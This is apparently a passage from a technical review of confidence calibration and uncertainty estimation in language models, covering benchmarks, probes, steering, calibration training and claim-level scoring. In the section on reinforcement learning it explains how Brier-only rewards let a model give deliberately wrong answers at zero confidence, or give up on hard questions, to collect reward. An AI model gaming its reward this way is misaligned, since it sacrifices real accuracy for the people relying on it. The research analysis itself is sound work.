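Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models. All but the smallest model made predictions of almost equal quality, so the difference comes from the confidence they stated. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls in step with accuracy, and a slope of 1 means it stays the same however hard the question is. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3's was 1.00. The prompt told every model,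 including the chat models, to reason step by step, so writing out some reasoning was not enough to produce the improvement.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a percentage with each answer.

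Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367, behind older Google models, so newer releases are not always better calibrated. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so more reasoning helped it only up to a point.

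The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which complicates the ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. Part of this improvement is easy to achieve, because a model only has to recognise the unknowable questions and state 25% for them. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini's, though this is a single person.

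### Asking compared with sampling

The largest comparison of self-report with agreement is Müller and colleagues' second experiment, which used 685,000 long responses from open-weight instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of seven sets, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, and sampled ten responses per prompt. They compared stated percentages, P(True), answer frequency and claim-conditioned probability.

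Of the four measures, only answer frequency was well calibrated. The stated percentages bunched at a few high values and had no meaningful relation to correctness in any instruction-tuned model. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models, the same polarisation seen with the answer letters in the first experiment. Some reasoning models were better at stating percentages, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss on the hardest science questions.

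These questions suit answer frequency because a program can count matching answers without an entailment model. Some were arithmetic questions with numerical answers. The others were multiple-choice, and the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. In free-form text, errors in judging whether two answers mean the same thing would also affect the score.

Meyer and colleagues found the opposite order with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Percentages stated with the answer had AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. A score requested in a second turn reached 0.920 and 0.959. They call this score P(True), but it is a number the model writes. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so moving one error in the ranking can change the AUROC by as much as 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.125 for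 Sonnet. Agreement was also at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four different scores. But all three samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, and more samples would probably not have exposed most of those.

| Study | Models | Questions | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trivia and school science | 10 | Stated figures better calibrated; ranking similar |
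| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic, dates, law, ethics and common sense | 5 | AUROC 0.730 for agreement, 0.564 for stated figures |
| Müller and colleagues | Open-weight models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Multiple-choice and arithmetic | 10 | Only agreement well calibrated |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 3 | AUROC 0.94–0.96 for stated figures, 0.77–0.79 for agreement |

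The type of question explains some of the disagreement, because models tend to repeat the same false fact but can make a different mistake each time they do a calculation. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, sampling raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Ou and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 fit this explanation, since agreement between samples worked better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA.

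The models and prompts also matter. Stated confidence failed even on the factual science questions in Müller and colleagues' sets, so the recent commercial models that Meyer and colleagues tested may be better at stating their confidence. The prompt alone accounts for part of the gap that Xiong and colleagues found. When GPT-3.5 gave several guesses in one reply, its AUROC rose to 0.652, and its ECE was 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 from five-sample agreement.

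A program can also combine the two signals. Xiong and colleagues weight each of the *M* sampled answers by its stated confidence *c<sub>i</sub>*:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{agrees}}c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}c_i}$$

Stated confidence can be used to weight each sampled answer. If eight samples give 1932 with a confidence of 0.9 and two give 1933 with 0.6, the score for 1932 is 7.2/8.4 = 0.86 instead of 0.8. With GPT-4, this weighting improved the AUROC on five of six question sets, but on GSM8K the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.410, which left the average unchanged at 0.669. Meyer and colleagues instead took a plain average of stated confidence and agreement between samples. This raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, with both changes well within the margin of error. Neither method is a safe default unless it has been tested on the intended model and task.

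### What confidence words mean

People disagree widely about what confidence words mean. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models translated words such as "likely" into roughly the same probabilities as people do. But models assign a higher probability to the same word when they judge the statement it accompanies to be true, and this bias is much larger in models than in people. If a second model converts "likely" into a number, the result may therefore depend partly on whether that model judges the answer to be true.

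How a model translates a word does not show how often it is right when it uses that word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. They compiled a table of human values for 115 phrases from psychological studies, then fitted a second table to the correctness of each model's answers. The values below are for GPT-4o on SciQ.

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
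|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Someone who reads "very likely" in GPT-4o's answer would expect the answer to be right about 85% of the time, but the fitted value is 36%. GPT-4o may use the phrase mainly on hard questions, so the fitted value does not show that it uses "very likely" to mean 36%. The exact values are also unreliable for rare phrases. The value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have exactly the same value, which suggests that the data barely separated them. Duan and colleagues pull the values of similarly worded phrases together to reduce this problem.

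Fitting the values to the model is still worthwhile. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of 0.41 with the human table, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with the fitted table. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, replacing the survey values with measured accuracies cut GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.148 to 0.028, although the ranking hardly changed.

A fitted table corrects the number that a program uses, but it doesn't change how a reader understands the word. If answers marked "very likely" are right only half the time, the interface should replace the phrase with "about even" or show the measured percentage. The percentage is less open to misunderstanding because people interpret the words so differently.

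## Why stated confidence departs from what the model encodes, and training to correct it

A model's hidden states can predict whether its answer is right much better than its stated confidence can. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared the two for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier using the hidden states reached 0.805, and 0.837 at the best of the six positions tried.

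### Two directions in the hidden states

The classifier is a linear probe, like the probes that predict semantic entropy. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers, often several thousand, in a hidden state **h**:

$$\text{prediction}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make its predictions best match the known outcomes of a set of examples. Moving **h** in the direction of **w** raises the prediction, and moving it at right angles to **w** leaves the prediction unchanged.

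In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two kinds of probe to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted accuracy, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

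They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{w}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_2\rVert}$$

The similarity between the directions of the accuracy and stated-confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This seems to suggest that the model encodes the two separately, but it does not by itself show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would also have a similarity near zero, and probes at right angles can still make similar predictions. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state nearly always rise and fall together, one probe can rely on the first and the other on the second.

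The relationship also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions from differences between average hidden states, for example the average at high stated confidence minus the average at low. The similarity between the two reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances and −0.63 when it had to rate them and solve the problem. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the instructions, although they call it "reasoning contamination".

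### Steering the stated figure

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates text:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

To obtain **v**, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question with 11 different prompts. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% at *α* = 0.75 and 18% at *α* = −0.75.

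To correct the stated confidence, their program uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving the question. It then picks the value of *α* that produces a stated confidence equal to that estimate on average. On MATH, this lowered calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar give no AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown.

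The method also averages 50 steered generations to produce each corrected score, although the score's information about accuracy comes from the probe. A program with access to the hidden states could simply report the probe's estimate. The probe reads only the question, so it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

### What probes and steering show about cause

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when stating its confidence. Steering shows that the confidence direction affects the stated figure, but not that the model has an unused estimate of its own accuracy, because the probe may instead detect features such as the question's topic or difficulty.

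In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 27B could predict whether an answer was correct from hidden states at positions in the text where changing those states had no effect on stated confidence. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use when it rates its confidence.

To find what the model uses to rate its confidence, researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. When the replacement came from a question on which the model had stated low confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not produce this fall. The model seems to form much of its rating right after the answer, before it has to state one.

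The rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The rating was still somewhat worse at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate stated confidence. They took wrong answers given with high confidence, substituted the correct answer, and kept the cases in which confidence fell. They then traced the fall to particular connections inside the models. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Because the selected cases were those in which the models stated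 less confidence in the correct answer than in their own wrong one, these connections may partly reflect the models' preference for their own answers.

Steering ten components lowered Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.063, with a Brier score of 0.146. Replacing the components' output with a fixed average lowered ECE further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score than steering, 0.161. The fixed average seems to have improved calibration but worsened ranking, probably because it erased some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

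### Training on answer frequency

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. One approach is to sample several answers to each training question, use them to set a confidence target, and fine-tune the model to write that target after its answer.

The training target for stated confidence can be the answer's frequency across samples or the share of samples that are correct. Answer frequency needs no answer key, but if the model repeats a misconception in every sample, the target is close to 100%. The share of correct samples is close to zero in that case, but computing it requires an answer key.

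Cacioli gave each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions a confidence target based on the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, from 5% if none were to 95% if all were. To keep the model from learning wrong answers, the preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the training data had almost no examples of low confidence. Training lowered the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required stopping under the plan's decision rule.

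Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets reached only 0.501. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It correctly answered 22.3% of the 494 questions on which it stated 5%, and 77.1% of the 498 on which it stated 95%. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. The results show that training improved ranking, and mapping 5% to 22% and 95% to 77% would correct the calibration.

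On MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on TriviaQA still fell to 49.7%, about as much as with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data are probably not the main reason for the drop. Cacioli treats the second result as exploratory because it comes from one training run of one model, after a change that was not in the plan.

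Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the original ten-sample signal and describes training as compressing that signal into one response. But the signal is a count of correct samples, which requires an answer key. A deployed system has no answer key, so sampling could not reach 0.999 in practice.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

Training can also do without targets and score the stated confidence directly against whether the answer was right. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*. The expected Brier penalty is

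$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The stated confidence *c* affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* = *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, and *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 1.0 gives only 0.30. Training on this penalty would push the model to claim certainty whenever *p* exceeded one half. The logarithmic score, −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, is proper, but it has no upper limit, so programs usually keep *c* slightly away from 0 and 1.

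Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score for supervised training in *ConfTuner*. Their loss averages the squared error over every percentage the model might write, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. They trained on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, and tested on four other question sets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the four other sets |
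|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |

AUROC also rose for all three models, so the training improved both calibration and ranking. The gain in calibration was smaller on the unfamiliar sets.

### Rewarding correct answers as well

Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each response the model generates and makes responses with high rewards more likely. Using the Brier score alone as the reward is risky because the model can change its answer as well as its confidence, and a wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that training Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier or logarithmic score alone reduced its accuracy to nearly zero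 on all four datasets.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a correct answer, in a method called RLCR:

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The weight on the Brier penalty matters, for example when *p* = 0.3.

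| Reward | Best attempt, honest confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 |

With the double penalty, a model earns more reward on average by giving up whenever *p* is below one half. Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of HotpotQA with some source texts missing. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero, but on an easier set it barely changed. A developer who tested on only one dataset could therefore miss the problem.

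*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem differently. The model first generates an answer, which then stays fixed while a logarithmic reward trains only the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Ordinary training for correctness gave an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, while RLCR reached 0.03 and 0.69 with almost the same accuracy. RLCR also had the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

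Like RLCR, the average token probability of the answer gave a better ranking on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, though its ECE was 0.36. On six unfamiliar question sets, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probability. A linear probe on the final layer scored only 0.53 on those sets, another sign that correctness probes transfer poorly to new tasks.

### How existing habits limit reinforcement learning

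Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three open-weight models before such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

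They show that the push towards or away from a confidence value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar{u})$$

where *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model states the value, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the value's expected reward and *ū* is the average reward. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time but states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.40 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.40 is 0.003. It would be 0.076, about 25 times as large, if the model stated the two values equally often. If training samples eight responses to the question, 0.40 will not appear at all 92% of the time.

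When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved probability among a few common confidence values. The trained model's confidence also adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, so the average across all responses is still 0.30. CalibSFT then selects the same number of responses for each target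 value, so that the model trains on the whole confidence scale. Wrong responses are used to train only the stated confidence, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

The table compares each trained model with the original. The first row comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained on HotpotQA. The other rows come from Wang and colleagues, who trained on mathematics and used eight sets of general questions as unfamiliar tasks.

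| Training | Familiar ECE | Familiar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 | Both |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 | Both |
| Rewarding Doubt, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.70 | Both |
| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 | Calibration only |
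| CalibSFT, then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 | Both |

On familiar tasks, every method improved both calibration and ranking. RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on these final tests even though AUROC had not risen during training, so the model's habits limit how much ranking improves but don't prevent improvement. On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error but made ranking worse, which a developer who checked only ECE would have missed.

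Even the best combination had an ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, twice its ECE on familiar ones. These training experiments all used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer and questions with checkable answers, so they did not test how well the methods work on larger models or open-ended writing.

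## Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the individual claims were right but only 46% of the sentences, because a single mistake makes a sentence wrong. A reader can't tell from one score for the whole biography which parts to check.

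Comparing whole answers can also mislead. Suppose a model knows twenty facts about a person and mentions eight of them in each biography it writes. One biography covers her family and the next covers her career. Neither entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups. Ten entirely true biographies can therefore score 2.30, the maximum for ten samples and the same score that ten different invented biographies would get.

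Bouchard and colleagues measured how well such scores track the share of correct claims in an answer. Semantic entropy, with its sign reversed so that higher means more certain, correlated with that share at 0.31 to 0.47 on biographies, depending on the model. On science and geography questions, the correlation was close to zero for four of the five models.

Resampling one sentence at a time does not help. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence often dealt with a different part of the person's life, so most of the variation came from the choice of topic.

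### Turning claims into questions

Their solution is to hold the topic fixed by asking a question about each claim:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the answer, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer. The prompt forbids yes-or-no questions and asks the model to leave the claim's own facts out of the question.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
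4. The program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes discrete semantic entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average over its questions.

For example, the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" might be checked with the question "When did the bridge open?" If the new answers are 1932, 1932 and 1933, the claim and two of the answers agree, and the entropy over the four texts is 0.56. If a second question asks for the decade and all three answers are "the 1930s", the entropy for that question is zero and the average over both questions is 0.28. Four texts allow only five different scores per question, so averaging over several questions also makes the scale finer.

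Including the original claim matters when the new answers agree with each other but not with the claim. If all three new answers are 1933, their entropy is zero, but adding the claim, which gives a different year, raises it to 0.56.

Farquhar and colleagues made two further changes for long answers. First, they counted two texts as matching if either one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "the 1930s" could match "1932". Second, because GPT-4 often refused to answer, they assigned the maximum entropy to any question where more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

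### The biography experiment

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They labelled the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were wrong.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" compares semantic entropy with two forms of self-report. One was GPT-4's answer when asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was P(True) with the new answers as alternatives, estimated from ten yes-or-no replies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both, and a larger area under the curve of accuracy against rejections.

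Its advantage was limited to the most uncertain claims. Once the program had rejected 20% of the claims, those that remained were slightly more accurate with P(True). Since 30% of the claims were wrong, a user who wanted to remove most of the errors would have to reject more than 20%, and P(True) might then work just as well. The sample is also small. With 45 wrong claims and 105 right ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.045, and probably more because claims from the same biography are not independent.

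### What the questions cost

Suppose an answer has 30 claims and the program asks five questions about each, with three new answers per question. That takes 450 generations. Each question leaves four texts to compare, which make six pairs, and the program checks each pair for entailment in both directions. The total is up to 1,800 checks, or 900 if all the texts agree and the program compares each one only with the first. Six questions per claim raise the totals to 540 generations and up to 2,160 checks. The new answers are short, but every prompt repeats the text written so far.

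Checking the claims against resampled answers takes far fewer generations. The program samples five additional complete answers, extracts the 30 claims once, and checks whether each sampled answer entails each claim. This takes six generations and 150 checks.

Checking the claims can still take more computation than generating the answers. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) used a large language model for the checks. Sampling five answers took an average of 1,331 tokens per topic, while checking the claims in all five against every answer took 135,597, because the model had to reread an answer for each check. A small entailment model needs much less computation. Bouchard and colleagues ran about 250 checks in roughly 20 seconds using a version of DeBERTa on a single Nvidia T4 GPU.

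### Sentences or claims, old answers or new questions

Bouchard and colleagues compared these options on 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They generated one answer to score and ten more for comparison. The table gives the average AUROC over five models, using the best variant of each method for each model.

| What is scored | What it is compared with | Biographies | Science and geography |
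|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whole sampled answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim | A network of claims and answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim | Answers to a new question | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Claim | Nothing; the model states its confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | Whole sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | The most similar sentence in each sample | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | Answers to new questions | 0.67 | 0.59 |

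The simplest claim-level method ties for first place. It gives a claim *c* the average probability that a sampled answer *y<sub>j</sub>* entails it:

$$\text{support}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(y_j\text{ entails }c)$$

Raising the number of samples from one to three increased the method's AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. On biographies, its calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.15, so its scores need a fitted mapping before a program can present them as probabilities.

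Sentences were harder to score than claims, partly because a sentence contained about five claims on average. If each claim is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all five claims in a sentence are right only 59% of the time. The sentence labels were also less reliable, which may account for some of the difference in AUROC. A second grading model agreed with the first on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

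The two procedures differ, which may explain why the poor result for new questions seems to contradict the biography experiment. Bouchard and colleagues asked one question per claim instead of six. They compared the new answers only with each other, so a claim would still get a high confidence score if the model consistently contradicted it. They also split each biography into 22 to 24 claims, compared with about seven in the GPT-4 experiment. They think very small claims are hard to turn into good questions.

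### When a sample leaves the claim out

Two biographies can differ only in which facts they mention, so a method that uses whole answers has to decide how to treat an omission. Suppose a sampled answer never mentions the opening date, and the entailment model gives the claim a probability of 0.02 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. Three common scores give very different results:

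| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *P*(entails) | 0.02 |
| Non-contradiction | 1 − *P*(contradicts) | 0.99 |
| Contrasted entailment | *P*(entails) / (*P*(entails) + *P*(contradicts)) | 0.67 |

The first score counts the omission against the claim, and the second counts it almost as support. The third is meant to ignore it but depends on two tiny probabilities. Swapping them would change the score to 0.33.

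Entailment was best at finding wrong claims for all five models on both sets of prompts. On biographies, its average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for non-contradiction. Omissions therefore seem informative, perhaps because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while an invented detail may appear only once. But a true, minor fact can also appear only once and receive a low score.

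### Adapting short-answer scores

Many existing uncertainty scores take a question and a short answer as input. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to apply 19 of these scores to the individual claims in a long answer.

The naive strategy pairs the original prompt with the claim, as if the claim were the whole answer. This can't work for a question-level score such as semantic entropy, because every claim in the answer shares a prompt and so gets the same score. The second strategy, question generation, writes a question for the claim and treats the claim as the answer. The third, question-answer generation, has the model answer that question itself. If the new answer matches the claim, the program scores the new answer. If it doesn't, the claim gets a very high uncertainty.

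They tried these strategies with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 biography prompts and 50 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. The third strategy generally had the highest PRR and the naive one the lowest. Writing five questions per claim nearly always improved the result, and averaging the five scores worked better than taking the lowest or the highest. Formally, the third strategy gives a mismatched answer infinite uncertainty. A program that averages the scores has to use a finite maximum instead, because otherwise one badly worded question would make the claim's average infinite.

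Even so, Bakman and colleagues report that the scores ranked claims clearly less well on both long-form sets than they ranked short answers. On TriviaQA, the short-answer set, the best single method had a PRR of 0.78 with Llama-3-8B and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because TriviaQA supplies reference answers, while a language model had to judge each claim in the long answers from search results.

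### When the samples share a false premise

Support from other samples can be misleading if an early mistake shapes everything that follows. Fan and colleagues give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography of an Irish architect by that name that included a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Three of the five samples described him as an Irish architect, so that claim had a support of 0.60. When asked separately about his profession three times, the model answered architect once and civil engineer twice.

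IUQ (interrogative uncertainty quantification) combines support with such questions. The model writes up to three questions per claim and answers each one three times without seeing the biography. It then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each question's answers contradict the claims made up to that point. The faithfulness *F* of a claim is one minus the average contradiction score. The scores for the profession were 0.5, 1 and 1, so *F* was 0.17.

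Because later claims may build on the false one, IUQ carries the penalty forward:

$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j\le i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

Here *λ* sets how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. The published formula for uncertainty multiplies *W* by the claim's support. Taken literally, this gives a claim with no support an uncertainty of zero, the reverse of the intended result. It is therefore safer to use the released code for IUQ and check whether higher scores mean more uncertainty or less.

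Across six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for support alone. On LongFact, the averages were 0.740 and 0.723. Token-probability scores did much worse. Claim-conditioned probability, which ignores alternatives with the same meaning, had 0.651 on biographies and 0.533 on LongFact.

Not all of the gain over support comes from finding false premises. In a control test, Fan and colleagues compared the new answers with claims that came after the one being scored and so could not have caused it. This still produced a little over 40% of the gain on both sets. Carrying the penalty forward added less than 0.01 to the average AUROC on each set.

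IUQ used 47% more tokens than a method based on support alone would need, counting the tokens spent on labelling claims as right or wrong for the experiment. A deployed system skips the labelling, which raises the increase to about 81%. That is a lot of extra tokens for a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, though it may be worthwhile for subjects the model has little information about.

Asking new questions doesn't always expose a made-up claim either. When the model answered a question about Byrne's awards without seeing the biography, it named other architecture prizes. The judging step found little contradiction and gave the false claim about his award a faithfulness score of 0.72. The claim did score low on support, because no other biography mentioned the award.

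### Networks of claims and answers

Another way to use the sampled answers is to draw a network that links each answer to the claims it entails. A claim's support is the number of answers linked to it. Closeness centrality measures how few steps separate a claim from every other claim and answer, so a claim scores higher if the answers that support it also contain other widely supported claims.

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, such measures never beat plain support by more than 0.01 in AUROC. With ten samples, they needed about 31 additional generations, compared with 11 for plain support, and three times as many entailment checks, because the program extracts and merges the claims from every sample. Some of them also produce scores that are not scaled like probabilities. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the network reaches a claim, ranked claims fairly well on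 biographies but had an ECE above 0.6.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, use structural entropy, which measures how hard it is to describe a network compactly. Their program sorts the claims and answers into groups within groups, choosing the arrangement with the lowest entropy it can find. A claim's score adds one term for each group *α* that contains it, down to the claim by itself:

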